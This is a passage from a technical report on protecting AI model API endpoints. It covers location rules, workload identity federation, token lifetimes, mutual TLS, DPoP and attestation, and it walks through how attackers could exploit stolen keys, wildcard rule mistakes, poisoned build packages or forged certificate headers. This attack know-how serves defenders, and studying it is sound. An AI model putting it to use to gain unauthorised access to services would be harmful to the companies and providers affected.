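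In a related attack, called server-side request forgery, the attacker tricks a web server into sending the request without logging in to it. Suppose the support product lets customers paste a link and then fetches the page. An attacker could paste the internal address of a model endpoint, and the product's server would connect to it from inside the approved network. An answer on Microsoft's documentation site recommends a layout where this could happen, in which a public web application connects over a private route to an Azure OpenAI resource with no public access. The layout is sensible because the public needs a way to reach the chatbot, but it also creates an indirect path from the internet to the private endpoint through the application.

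The attacker gains less if the endpoint also checks credentials. A simple link-fetching feature sends its request without the product's API key, so Azure OpenAI should refuse it, but an internal server that answers anyone on the network may accept it. The attack is more dangerous if the attacker can control the headers and already has a key, or if the server adds its own key to every request it sends.

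The attacker may instead use the web server to read temporary cloud credentials from an address available only inside the machine. An intruder did this to Capital One, an American bank, in 2019. If the attacker copies those credentials to another computer, the policy above would block model calls from it, so the attacker would have to keep sending requests through the tricked server.

Application developers can block link-fetching features from connecting to private addresses, but this stops some legitimate tools from working. In *Cursor can not work with Azure OpenAI*, shawnzhang.dev reported that the coding tool Cursor could not use a private Azure endpoint. According to a forum reply, Cursor relays such requests through its own servers, which refuse connections to private address ranges to defend against forged requests. Cursor therefore needs a public endpoint secured by an API key. A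 company that opens one for its developers gives up the network restriction on that resource, so it should at least use a resource separate from production.

### The zero-trust argument

These cases support an objection to relying on location at all. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set out the standard version in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the NIST publication numbered SP 800-207. They hold that network location alone does not imply trust, and that a request from an organisation's own network must meet the same security requirements as one from any other network. Applied to inference requests, the argument has four premises:

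1. Attackers sometimes get into private networks, so the operator of a model should plan as if one were already there.
2. A location check treats every caller behind the same boundary alike, so it cannot separate the attacker from the approved software.
3. Some legitimate callers are outside the boundary, because people work from home and companies use contractors and outside cloud services.
4. Permission to use a model should depend on evidence about the particular caller.

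The first two premises imply that a request from inside the network may be hostile, and the third implies that a request from outside may be legitimate. Location is therefore weak evidence about the caller, and under the fourth premise it can't justify access on its own. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind a network boundary to the part of an airport beyond the security checkpoint, where everyone has passed the same screening and the airport trusts them all to the level that screening established.

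The evidence for the first premise is good. The intruders Brucato describes got into a web server through a known flaw, and the proxy trade gives thieves a reason to stay on such machines. The support company is evidence for the third premise, because two of its own callers, the developer and the contractor, work outside its production network.

The second premise depends on where the company draws the boundary. A location check comes close to identifying the software if the private network contains only the support product, but it provides almost no information about which program is calling if the network contains a hundred. If an engineer later adds a monitoring tool to the support product's network, that tool also gets the approved location, perhaps without anyone reviewing the model's access rules. Location then no longer distinguishes the tool from the support product.

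Defenders of location rules can accept all four premises, because the conclusion is only about using location *alone*. Rose and colleagues include network location among the facts that an access policy may consider. The disagreement is about how to combine the conditions. A service can accept a request if it has a valid credential *or* comes from an approved network, as an internal model server with no login effectively does. The zero-trust argument rules this out, since an intruder needs to defeat only one check. If the service requires both, the intruder has to defeat both.

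How much a location rule helps depends on how the key leaks. If *k* is the chance that a thief obtains a key, and *n* is the chance that the thief can then send requests from the approved network, the rule reduces the chance of misuse from *k* to *k* × *n*. For a key published on GitHub, *n* is usually small, because most people who find it can't access the company's network. But if the thief took the key from a production server they still control, *n* is close to one and the rule adds almost no protection. The published thefts include both kinds of leak, so neither value is a safe assumption for every company.

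A network rule could still block a request if an attacker obtained a falsely signed identity. Anthropic warns that its system for accepting workload identities is only as strong as the outside provider that signs them, and advises customers to pair it with other controls. The network rule adds protection only if the same failure doesn't defeat both checks. If one administrator account can both issue identities and edit the allowlist, an attacker who takes over that account could bypass both.

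A sample organisation policy on the AWS security blog combines the two checks to limit where the credentials of Amazon's virtual machines work. AWS gives each machine temporary credentials and can record the network of the machine that received them. The policy compares that network with the one a later request comes from. If someone steals the credentials and uses them from a different network, the request fails the check, even if the company has approved that network. The sample also exempts any role with a particular tag, so the company has to control who can add that tag.

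The remaining objections are that someone has to update the lists when developers' home addresses change, and that a team with an address rule may take less care with its keys. OpenAI warns that the allowlist does not replace secure key storage or regular replacement of keys. The production cluster has a single stable address, so its rule would take little work to maintain and would stop anyone who found the key in a public file from using it. For the developer's laptop, the company could send alerts about requests from unfamiliar addresses instead of refusing them. The build system is harder to restrict because its jobs run on addresses that other customers also use, so the provider needs proof of which job is calling.

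## Identifying the workload that sends the request

The firm that runs the support company's build jobs can tell them apart from other customers' jobs because it starts every job itself. With workload identity, the firm gives each job a signed token describing it, and the job sends that token to the model provider instead of an API key. The same method can distinguish the support product from the neglected analytics tool in the production cluster, even though they share a source address.

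Workload identity federation lets a service accept identities from another organisation's platform and exchange them for short-lived access. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) traces the practice to Google Cloud in 2021. Federation became generally available on the Claude API in June, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI offers it for its API and, in beta, for its coding agent Codex.

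### From a signed token to an access token

Suppose the company's build system is GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs when developers change code stored on GitHub. An administrator registers GitHub with the model provider as an issuer, so that the provider will consider tokens from GitHub. The administrator also creates a service account for the jobs to act as, and writes a rule specifying which tokens give access to it.

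When a job starts, it asks GitHub for an identity token. The token contains a set of claims, which are statements about the job, and GitHub's signature over them. A job that tests the main branch, the version of the code that goes to customers, might receive these claims:

| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | GitHub Actions | The issuer, which signed the token |
| aud | Claude API | The audience, or the service that the token is for |
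| sub | repo:support-co/chatbot:ref:refs/heads/main | The subject, or the workload that the token identifies |
| ref | refs/heads/main | The branch of the code |
| iat | 12:00 | The time of issue |
| exp | 12:05 | The time of expiry |

In a real token, the first two values are web addresses and the times are counts of seconds. GitHub signs the claims with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone who obtains the token can read the claims, but changing the branch name would invalidate the signature.

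The job sends the token to the provider's exchange service, which does the following:

1. It finds the issuer's public key and checks the signature.
2. It compares the issuer and audience with the values that the administrator entered.
3. It checks that the token has not expired.
4. It compares the subject and any other claims with the rule.
5. If everything matches, it returns an access token that acts as the service account.

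The job then sends the access token with each inference request, as it would an API key.

Anthropic's *WIF reference* lists only signature methods that use a private key for signing and a public key for checking. Anthropic rejects unsigned tokens and tokens signed with HMAC, which uses the same secret for signing and checking. A careless service that accepted both kinds of signature might treat the issuer's public key as an HMAC secret, and anyone could then use that key to forge a token.

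The audience check matters when a job has tokens for several services. The build job may use a second GitHub token to upload finished software to Amazon. If someone steals that token and sends it to Anthropic, the exchange fails because the token's audience is Amazon, even though its signature and subject are correct.

Checking the issuer proves little when strangers use the same one. All of GitHub's ordinary customers share an issuer, and each job chooses its own audience, so a stranger can get a genuine GitHub token for the Claude API from their own repository. Only the claims about the repository distinguish that token from the company's. Google Cloud also uses one issuer for the tokens it gives to many customers' virtual machines. For these tokens, OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Google Cloud* recommends matching the subject, a stable number that identifies the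 Google service account. Anthropic won't accept a rule that tests only the audience, because such a rule would admit every token from the issuer.

The production cluster can have its own token issuer. Kubernetes, which manages many such clusters, can sign tokens for the containers in them. The support product's token might have the subject "system:serviceaccount:prod:support", and the analytics tool's token "system:serviceaccount:prod:analytics". A rule that requires the support product's subject will reject the analytics tool's token. An intruder who controls the analytics tool would then also have to obtain the support product's token, for example by breaking out of the tool's container.

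When Anthropic refuses an exchange because of the token or the rule, it returns the same "Authentication failed" message whichever check failed, so a stranger can't work out the rule by trying different tokens and comparing the errors. OpenAI's address error, by contrast, shows someone with a stolen key that the key is probably real. Anthropic's customer can usually find the reason for a refusal in its account's authentication history.

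The rule also limits what the access token can do. By default, Anthropic gives the token the same access as an API key for the workspace, which includes stored files and managed agents as well as models. The company's build tests only need to call a model, so the company can choose a narrower scope that covers only inference and a few related functions. The tests would still run, and someone who stole the token could not use it to reach the files.

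### How SPIRE checks a process before issuing an identity

GitHub can describe a build job because it launched the job. A company that runs programs on its own servers needs another way to find out which program is requesting an identity. It can't rely on the name a program reports, since an intruder's program could report the same one. Putting a password in each program would bring back the long-lived secret that the company wants to remove.

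SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is the main open-source software that implements it. According to Segat, a central SPIRE server signs the identities and an agent runs on each machine. The agent first proves to the server which machine it is on, using a document from the cloud provider, a secret installed when the company set up the machine, or a security chip called a trusted platform module.

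A program on that machine then requests an identity from the agent through a local connection, without needing a password. The agent queries the operating system, Kubernetes or the container software about the process at the other end of the connection, and compares the result with entries an administrator has registered.

Anthropic's *Use WIF with SPIFFE* gives an example entry for a program that calls Claude. SPIRE issues the identity only if the process is in a Kubernetes namespace (a named section of a cluster) called "inference" and runs under a Kubernetes service account called "worker". The program can then get a signed token whose subject ends in "/ns/inference/sa/worker". SPIRE's tokens last five minutes by default.

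The identity is only as specific as the properties the entry tests. The example entry doesn't test the program's code, so an intruder who can start a container in the "inference" namespace under the "worker" account will receive the same identity as the real program. On a server without Kubernetes, an entry may test only the user ID of the process, so every program running under that ID would qualify. The company therefore has to control who can start programs that match an entry.

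It also has to protect the token after SPIRE issues it. In Anthropic's example, a helper program writes the token to a file that the application reads. Anthropic recommends keeping this file in an in-memory volume that only the helper and the application share, so that the token never reaches the disk.

A company that already uses SPIRE may need to adjust its settings before a model provider will accept its tokens. The SPIFFE standard doesn't require a token to state its issuer or when it was issued, but Anthropic and OpenAI both do. They also require the token's header to identify the key that signed it.

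### The Claude and OpenAI versions

The two services follow the same sequence, but they differ in ways that affect how much a thief can do:

| | Claude API | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of rule | The caller names one rule | The caller names an issuer and a service account, and exactly one mapping must match |
| Longest setting for an access token | 24 hours | One hour |
| Can the access token outlast the platform's token? | Yes, within a limit | No |
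| Reuse of a platform token | Refused by default if the token has a unique identifier | Not among the documented checks |
| Access to administrative functions | Available if a rule grants it | Not available |

OpenAI calls a rule that links a set of claims to a service account a "mapping". According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, its access tokens still have to pass the IP allowlist. The company could therefore give its support product a federated identity and also require the product's requests to come from 203.0.113.10. An intruder who copied the product's access token to another network would fail the address check. The build system can't use this protection because its addresses change, so its mapping has to be more precise. OpenAI's API can also exchange a certificate in place of a signed token.

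Anthropic's single-use check helps when someone copies the platform's token before the exchange. If the real job has already used the token, the thief's attempt fails. If the thief uses it first, the thief gets access, but the job's exchange then fails and the authentication history records the reuse. That failure could be an early sign of theft, though Anthropic says retry loops are the usual cause. An administrator can turn off the check for an issuer that can't supply new tokens often enough, but every rule that depends on that issuer then loses the protection.

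On the Claude API, a workload with full administrative scope can create new rules for ordinary model access. A thief who stole its token could add a rule that admits their own GitHub repository, and keep using models after the company fixed the original weakness. OpenAI doesn't accept federated tokens at its administrative endpoints, so a thief would need a separate administrative key to do this.

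### A rule for GitHub Actions

OpenAI's main example mapping shows how a rule can admit more jobs than its author intended. The subject of a GitHub token begins with the repository, but the rest depends on what started the job. If a change to the main branch started it, the subject ends in "ref:refs/heads/main". A job that deploys to an environment called "production" has a subject that ends in "environment:production" and doesn't include a branch.

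If the company requires the exact subject for the main branch, its deployment job will fail. One solution is to replace the end of the subject with an asterisk:

`repo:support-co/chatbot:*`

OpenAI treats the asterisk as a wildcard that matches any ending. The deployment job now passes, but so does a job on any other branch. Suppose a developer can create branches but needs a colleague's approval to change main. The developer could create a branch called "experiment" and, without a colleague's review, edit a build job there so that it requests a GitHub token and exchanges it for model access.

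To close the gap, OpenAI's example adds a second condition. An administrator tells OpenAI to combine the repository and branch claims into one value, then requires that value to be exactly this:

`support-co/chatbot@refs/heads/main`

OpenAI issues an access token only if every condition in the mapping matches, so the wildcard can no longer admit the experimental branch:

| Job | End of the subject | Wildcard alone | Wildcard and branch |
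|---|---|---|---|
| Change to main | ref:refs/heads/main | Accepts | Accepts |
| Change to "experiment" | ref:refs/heads/experiment | Accepts | Refuses |
| Proposed change (a pull request) | pull_request | Accepts | Refuses |
| Production deployment from main | environment:production | Accepts | Accepts |

Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* recommends the same combination and suggests the wildcard only when a rule must cover several kinds of event. If the company needs to admit only one kind of job, an exact subject is simpler and leaves less room for error.

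The branch condition still accepts every job on main. For sensitive access, the rule in OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* also checks which file contains the job's instructions. The job's displayed name is less reliable because two files can use the same name. The company could also require a person to approve each use of the production environment, then write the rule to accept only jobs that use that environment.

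A small mistake in the wildcard can let in strangers' repositories. The subject "repo:support-co*" would match every repository belonging to the company, but also one belonging to a stranger who registered the name "support-co-tests" on GitHub. Putting a slash before the asterisk, as in "repo:support-co/*", excludes the stranger. OpenAI rejects an asterisk on its own, but "repo:*" appears to satisfy its requirement for some text before the asterisk, and would match the usual subject of any GitHub repository. Anthropic recommends a separate condition on the repository's owner, which would catch both mistakes.

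A name can also pass to a new owner. If the company changed its name on GitHub and a stranger took the old one, a rule for the old name might accept the stranger's tokens, much as an outdated allowlist can admit the next holder of an address. OpenAI advises customers to review their mappings after someone renames or transfers a repository.

### How long a stolen access token works

The access token is a bearer credential, so a thief who copies it can use it until it expires. On the Claude API its lifetime depends on two numbers. One is the lifetime that the administrator sets in the rule, which can be between 60 seconds and 24 hours. The other is how much time the platform's token has left when the workload exchanges it. If *T* is the setting and *R* is the remaining time, both in seconds, the access token lasts

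*L* = max(60, min(*T*, 2*R*)).

Anthropic sets the access token's lifetime to the configured value or twice the time left on the platform's token, whichever is shorter, with a minimum of one minute. For example, if the configured value is 3,600 seconds and the platform's token has 600 seconds left, the access token lasts 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes.

OpenAI's limit is stricter, because its access token can't outlast the platform's token. The table compares the two services when the Claude rule has a setting of 3,600 seconds:

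| Time left on the platform's token | Claude access token | OpenAI access token, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 seconds | 3,600 seconds | 3,600 seconds |
| 600 seconds | 1,200 seconds | 600 seconds |
| 300 seconds | 600 seconds | 300 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |

Anthropic says the doubling keeps its tokens from outliving the original identity by more than a small margin, but that margin can be as long as the time left on the original token when it is exchanged. In the worked example, the Claude token remains valid for ten minutes after the platform's token expires. The doubling does make short-lived platform tokens easier to use. GitHub's last about five minutes, so exchanging one immediately gives about ten minutes of Claude access.

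By default, Anthropic rejects a platform token with a total lifetime of more than an hour. Twice that is two hours, so an administrator who chose the 24-hour setting would get about two hours at most, unless they also raised the one-hour limit for the issuer.

Short token lifetimes limit how many calls a thief can make. In the theft that Google linked to Jet Night, the supplier made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, or about 62,500 an hour. At that rate, a thief could make about 62,500 calls with a token that expires in an hour. With one that expires in five minutes, the thief could make about 5,200, roughly 99 percent fewer than the supplier made.

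A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment has about 30 minutes left on average, enough for about 31,000 calls. All these figures assume a steady rate, but the burst in CrowdStrike's case took only two minutes, so a five-minute token could have allowed all of it. A company worried about a fast attack also needs a limit on requests or spending.

Short lifetimes help more when there is a delay between the leak and the theft. Permiso's exposed key attracted heavy use about six weeks after the team published it, by which time any access token would have expired. Build logs can create the same delay. In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a popular add-on for GitHub Actions, so that it copied secrets from the build machine's memory into the job's log. Anyone who read a public log days later could have used an API key from it, but a ten-minute access token would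 already have expired.

Expiry doesn't stop an intruder who still controls the workload, because the intruder can ask the platform for a new token and exchange that one too. The company has to remove the intruder or disable the rule. For Codex, OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference* states that disabling a rule also revokes the access tokens already issued under it. Editing a rule affects only new exchanges, so an administrator who narrows one during an attack could leave the intruder's current token working for up to an hour under the longest setting. OpenAI suggests starting with a ten-minute token lifetime.

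### A compromised platform or an approved build

If an intruder steals the key that the production cluster uses to sign tokens, they can write a token with any subject. The signature will be valid, so the model provider has no reason to refuse the token. An intruder who can't steal the key may be able to add their own public key to the list that the cluster publishes, then sign tokens with the matching private key.

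Segat objects that existing federation systems have "a single point of compromise" and no tamper-evident record of which organisations belong. He proposes putting the trusted keys on a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single party controls. This could expose an unauthorised change to the list, but it wouldn't detect a thief using a stolen key already on it.

Separate issuers limit the damage from a stolen signing key. If the company's staging cluster has its own key, a thief who steals it can't sign tokens for the production issuer. This protection fails if any rule lets tokens from the staging issuer use the production service account.

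After a key theft, the company has to stop the model provider from accepting the stolen key. OpenAI caches the public keys it fetches from the issuer for 600 seconds, so it may accept the stolen key for up to ten minutes after the issuer removes it. If the company uploaded the keys by hand because its cluster isn't reachable from the internet, OpenAI will keep accepting the stolen key until someone replaces the upload. Access tokens the thief already obtained may also remain valid until they expire or the company revokes them.

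An attacker can also use a genuine identity without stealing any keys, by getting malicious code into an approved build. Any code that runs in a GitHub job can use the job's access to request a token. Suppose the company's test job installs fifty software packages and then calls Claude. If an attacker has altered one of the packages, its code can request a GitHub token during the installation. The token will contain the correct owner and branch, because the job does belong to the company and run on the main branch, so it will satisfy the rule.

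The company can make this harder by calling the model from a separate job that installs as few packages as possible, and letting only that job request a token. It should also use different service accounts for builds and production. A malicious package in a test could then spend the testing budget, but it couldn't act as the support product or use that product's permissions.

OpenAI warns against giving access to jobs triggered by pull requests from untrusted forks, which are copies of a repository that other people control, because these jobs may run an attacker's code. A branch condition normally blocks them. But GitHub also lets a pull request trigger a job that runs in the context of the main repository. If that job downloads and runs the proposed code, the code may receive an identity that passes the branch condition.

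### API keys left behind

Federation adds a safer way into the account, but it doesn't close the old one. During a migration, the company will usually have both an API key and a federation rule for the same program. Anthropic's client library looks for credentials in this order:

1. A credential written into the application's code
2. An API key or access token in the program's environment variables
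3. A configuration profile named in an environment variable
4. The federation settings in the environment variables
5. The default configuration profile

The program uses the first credential it finds. If an engineer sets up federation but forgets to remove the API key from the environment, the program keeps using the key. Requests still succeed, so the engineer may believe that the migration worked. In its June documentation, Anthropic warned that a leftover key "silently shadows federation". The command "ant auth status" in Anthropic's command-line tool shows which credential the program is using.

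Codex uses the opposite order. If either of its two federation variables is present, it chooses federation over API keys and saved logins. If the other variable is missing, Codex reports an incomplete configuration. This error could interrupt work during a migration, but an engineer will notice it. Anthropic's order lets the company prepare federation while the program keeps running on the old key, but the company may never finish the migration.

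Removing the key from the program isn't enough either, because a copy may remain in a code repository, a backup or an employee's notes. A thief could use that copy until the company deletes the key from its account with the provider, regardless of the order in which the company's software looks for credentials. Anthropic's migration instructions therefore end with deleting the key, after the customer has confirmed that the program works with federation.

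OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one service, issues federated access tokens that last no more than 15 minutes, but each token acts as an existing API key in the customer's account. The customer has to keep that key active instead of deleting it, and should therefore make sure that no copies of the key's secret remain.

Many organisations haven't yet retired keys. According to a figure that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9 percent of organisations treat AI agents as having their own identities. Once a company has retired its keys, a thief can steal only a short-lived token from the program, but can still use it from another machine until it expires.

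## Binding a credential to its holder and to tested hardware or software

A stolen access token works until it expires, even if it is short-lived. A service can prevent this by requiring the caller to prove that it holds a private key, which the caller uses for signing and never sends to anyone. A token that works only with its holder's private key is called sender-constrained.

### How mutual TLS works

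In mutual TLS, the client and server prove their identities to each other. To set this up, the company generates a pair of keys for the support product. The private key stays with the product. A certificate authority, which the company can run itself, signs a certificate linking the public key to a name such as "support-prod". The company gives the model provider the authority's own certificate, called a root, so that the provider can recognise certificates the authority has signed.

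When the product connects using TLS 1.3, the current version, the following happens:

1. The client and server exchange random numbers and temporary public keys, and use them to compute the keys that will encrypt the connection.
2. The server asks for a client certificate. It also sends its own certificate and a signature.
3. The client checks these and sends its certificate.
4. The client hashes all the messages exchanged so far and signs the result with its private key.
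5. The server checks this signature using the public key in the client's certificate. It also checks that the certificate leads back to a root it accepts and has not expired.

The client's signature is

*σ* = Sign(*sk*, label ‖ H(*m*₁ ‖ *m*₂ ‖ … ‖ *m*ₙ)),

where *sk* is the private key, H is a hash function, *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the messages so far, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The label is a fixed text marking this as a client's signature.

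A client's certificate isn't secret. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues note in *RFC 8705*, an internet standard for using mutual TLS with access tokens, that TLS versions before 1.3 sent the certificate unencrypted, so anyone watching the network could copy it. But someone who sends a copied certificate can't produce the signature that must follow it. An old signature won't work either, because the server chooses a new random number for each connection, which changes the hash the client has to sign. A fake server can't collect a signature and pass it to the real provider, because the signed messages include the fake server's certificate.

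Some providers already let customers require client certificates. According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, uploading a root certificate has no effect until the customer activates it for a project or the whole organisation. After that, each request needs an accepted client certificate as well as its usual API key or token. An API key found on GitHub would then be useless to someone without the customer's certificate and private key.

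xAI, which develops the Grok models, applies its certificate setting to a whole team. If the team requires certificates, xAI rejects requests sent to its ordinary address. The support company would have to contact xAI to let the developer's laptop keep using a key without a certificate.

OpenAI's certificate check, like its IP allowlist, doesn't work with Private Link.

### Tokens that work with only one key

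Mutual TLS proves who is at the other end of a connection, but it doesn't show that a token belongs to that client. Campbell and colleagues add this link by putting a hash of the client's certificate in the token. When the client uses the token, the service hashes the certificate from the current connection and compares the two values. It accepts the token only if

SHA-256(certificate on this connection) = hash in the token.

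If they differ, the service returns a 401 error. If they match, the caller holds the private key of the client that originally received the token, because the handshake has already tested for that key.

The service can make this comparison without trusting whoever signed the certificate, so a client can sign its own. But the client has to get a new token whenever it renews its certificate. The service also has to request the certificate before it can read the token, because the token arrives only after the handshake. This is one reason to run mutual TLS on a separate host name, as OpenAI and xAI do.

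Some clients can't easily use certificates. Browsers, for example, tend to interrupt the user with a window asking which certificate to send. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define an alternative called DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. The client signs a short statement, called a proof, for every HTTP request and sends it in a header. For a request to a model, the proof might contain the following:

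| Part of the proof | Example | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|
| jwk | The client's public key | It verifies the signature and matches the key in the token |
| htm | POST | It matches the HTTP method |
| htu | The address of the model endpoint | It matches the address of this request |
| iat | 12:05:00 | The client made the proof recently |
| jti | A random identifier | The service has not seen it before |
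| ath | A hash of the access token | The proof belongs to this token |
| nonce | A value that the service supplied (optional) | It is a recent value |

Someone who copies only the token can't sign a new proof. If they also copy a proof, they have little time to use it, since Fett and colleagues recommend accepting proofs for only seconds or minutes. A service can reject any reused proof by recording the random identifiers, but this may be impractical if many servers answer at the same address and don't share their records.

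DPoP signs the method and address of a request but not its body. Many inference services accept every prompt at one address and read the model name from the body, so an attacker who intercepts a token and an unused proof could attach them to a different prompt, or to a request for a more expensive model if the token permits it. TLS normally prevents this interception, so the risk is greatest at a proxy that decrypts requests before passing them on.

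Every service that accepts the token also has to support DPoP. A service that doesn't would probably ignore the key information and treat the token as an ordinary bearer token. A thief could then use a copied token there without proving possession of the key.

### OpenAI's exchange of certificates for tokens

A company can use a certificate to get short-lived tokens from OpenAI, so that it no longer needs an API key. OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* explains the procedure. (X.509 is the standard format for certificates.) For the support product, it would work like this:

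1. The company activates its root and writes a rule that lets a certificate named "support-prod" use a particular service account.
2. The product connects to OpenAI's token service with mutual TLS and asks for a token.
3. OpenAI checks the certificate and returns a token that lasts at most an hour and never outlasts the certificate.
4. The product connects to the model endpoint, again with mutual TLS, and sends the token with its request.
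5. OpenAI checks the token and the certificate separately.

An outsider who copies a token cannot use it because they have no accepted certificate. But OpenAI states that the token is not bound to the certificate used to obtain it. The token can therefore work with any other certificate that passes the same checks.

Suppose the company's build system has its own certificate from the same root, and a malicious package in a build job finds one of the support product's tokens in a shared log. The package can send that token with the build system's certificate, and OpenAI will treat the request as coming from the support product's service account. If the token contained a hash of the support product's certificate, as Campbell and colleagues recommend, the build system's certificate wouldn't match and the request would fail.

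The company can reduce this risk by giving production its own root and activating it only for the production project. It should also avoid activating the build system's root for the whole organisation, because OpenAI accepts certificates that lead to a root active at either the project or the organisation level.

Names in certificates create another risk. If the company activates a root belonging to the contractor's firm so that the contractor can connect, the firm could sign itself a certificate named "support-prod", and the rule for the support product might accept it. Campbell and colleagues warn about this kind of impersonation and advise services to trust only a few authorities. OpenAI lets customers attach a filter to each root, so the company could accept certificates from the contractor's root only if their names begin with "contractor-". It should also activate that root only for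 the contractor's project.

OpenAI also permits a rule that omits the name and sets no other conditions on the certificate's contents. Such a rule would let any workload use the service account if its certificate passes the other checks.

### When a load balancer ends the encrypted connection

When a load balancer terminates the TLS connection, the model server behind it does not receive the client's signature. The load balancer can check the signature and send the model server a description of the certificate in a header, but the model server has to trust that description.

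If an attacker can reach the model server directly, or the balancer passes along a certificate header written by the caller, the attacker can copy the support product's certificate into the header and impersonate the product. The attacker doesn't need the private key, because the model server has no signature to check. With a certificate-bound token, the attacker would also need a copy of the token, but the binding would offer no protection because the copied certificate would match the hash in the token.

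Campbell and colleagues' standard does not cover how the balancer securely passes certificate details to the server. As with the address header, the balancer should discard any certificate details the caller wrote, and the operator should block direct connections to the model server. Even then, someone who takes over the balancer can attribute requests to any client.

The same problem can arise on the customer's side. If the support company's outgoing proxy decrypts traffic, the product can't complete a handshake with the provider through it, so the proxy needs its own certificate and private key. The provider can then verify the proxy but not the program behind it. The company could avoid this by exempting traffic to the model endpoint from decryption.

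A DPoP proof is in a header, so it can pass through a proxy or load balancer, and the model server can check the client's signature itself. Because a proxy may have changed the request's address, the server has to compare the address in the proof with the one the client originally used. A malicious proxy could still replace the prompt, which the proof does not cover.

### Testing the machine before giving it a key

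A caller can prove that it has a private key without showing what software it is running. Remote attestation provides evidence about that software. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier evaluates that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. If the support company wanted to attest its production server to a model provider, the server would be the attester and the provider would be the relying party. The provider could verify the evidence itself or use another organisation as the verifier.

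The evidence usually includes measurements, which are hashes of software and its settings. A common method combines them in a chain as the machine starts:

*M*ᵢ = H(*M*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*component*ᵢ)).

Here *M*ᵢ is the measurement after adding component *i*. For example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it. The bootloader then measures the operating system, which can measure the support product. If someone has changed the bootloader, the final value will differ from the expected one, even if everything after it is unchanged. The initial code must be difficult to alter, because nothing earlier has measured it.

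Hardware can also isolate the software while it runs. A trusted execution environment is a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the cloud company's management software can't read it. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and a random challenge from the party requesting the evidence.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks on such a report: the signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer, the measurement must match an approved value, and the challenge must be fresh. Without a fresh challenge, an attacker could save a report from a clean machine, install different software, and then send the old report.

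A fresh report can still come from the wrong machine, because an attacker could forward the challenge to an approved server and return that server's answer. To prevent this, the protected software can create a key pair and include a hash of the public key in the report. The caller then has to use the matching private key when it connects.

Attestation can also control whether a machine receives a secret. In one of Birkholz and colleagues' examples, a manufacturer installs an encrypted machine learning model on a customer's device and sends the decryption key only after the device passes attestation. A company could similarly issue the support product's certificate only after the product's server passes. The product would then use mutual TLS for ordinary requests, without repeating the full attestation each time. But if the certificate lasted a day, the server could change during that day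 without losing access, so a shorter lifetime or more frequent checks would be safer.

### Attesting the server and attesting the caller

Most confidential inference systems attest the server to the user, so that users can check which software will process their prompts. They also try to keep the machine's operator from reading those prompts. Bicakci cites Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing, which runs a model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its runtime and its system prompt. Anthropic has published an approach that also covers the privacy of prompts and outputs.

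These systems protect the support company from a dishonest or compromised host, but not from someone who has stolen its API key, because the thief can use the same attested server. The model service can check a request's origin only if the caller provides evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for power grids and chemical plants, where equipment could accept commands only from devices that had passed attestation.

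Anthropic already offers caller attestation for iPhone and Mac apps through Apple's App Attest, described in the first section. This suits a company whose customers use Claude directly from an app, but it doesn't cover the support company's production cluster.

A company can verify its own servers in part by having SPIRE check each machine's security chip, as described earlier. The model provider receives only the resulting identity token, so it must trust that the company tested the machine properly. That trust is reasonable when the company is protecting its own account, but less so when a developer limits a dangerous model to approved partners, because a partner could relax its tests to let in an unapproved colleague. In that case, the developer would need to evaluate the hardware evidence itself or choose an independent verifier.

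Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes tying AI agents' access more closely to attestation. Each agent would receive a short-lived token for a particular kind of action, tied to the measurement of its protected environment. A compromised program elsewhere on the machine then couldn't reuse the token. The design covers agents' actions, so a model service would have to adapt it for inference requests. Sharma tested the design's safety rules in a small abstract model with 324 distinct states, but left tests on production hardware for future work.

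### A copied token, a copied key and an intruder inside

The protections differ most when a thief has copied only a token. They differ much less when an intruder can control the approved software:

| Protection | Copied token | Copied private key | Intruder inside the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Works until it expires | There is no key to copy | Works |
| OpenAI's certificate exchange | Fails without an accepted certificate and its key | The thief can request new tokens | Works |
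| Certificate-bound token | Fails, even with a different accepted certificate | Works if the thief can also copy or request a token | Works |
| DPoP | Fails without a valid proof | Works if the thief can also copy or request a token | Works, and the intruder may be able to prepare proofs for later |
| Attestation with a hardware-protected key and a bound token | Fails without the key | The hardware is designed to prevent copying | Usually works if the intruder takes over after the test |

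A private key stored in an ordinary file is almost as easy to steal as an API key. The attackers who altered the GitHub add-on could have copied one from the build machine's memory. But unlike a token, the key is never sent, so it shouldn't appear in the provider's logs or in a decrypted request.

OpenAI's certificate exchange makes the private key especially valuable to a thief, who can use it with the certificate and the identifiers for the rule and service account to obtain access tokens without an API key. If the company used mutual TLS with an API key instead, the thief would need to steal both the private key and the API key. This helps only if the company stores them separately. The API key would also lack a short expiry time.

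Replacing a stolen key can also take some planning. A certificate authority normally publishes a list of certificates it has withdrawn, but OpenAI doesn't check such lists. The company could deactivate the root, which would block every certificate that depends on it, or add a filter that excludes the stolen certificate by name. OpenAI's documented filters can't test serial numbers, so the replacement certificate would need a new name, such as "support-prod-2". Once the filter took effect, the thief's existing tokens would fail too, unless the thief had another accepted certificate.

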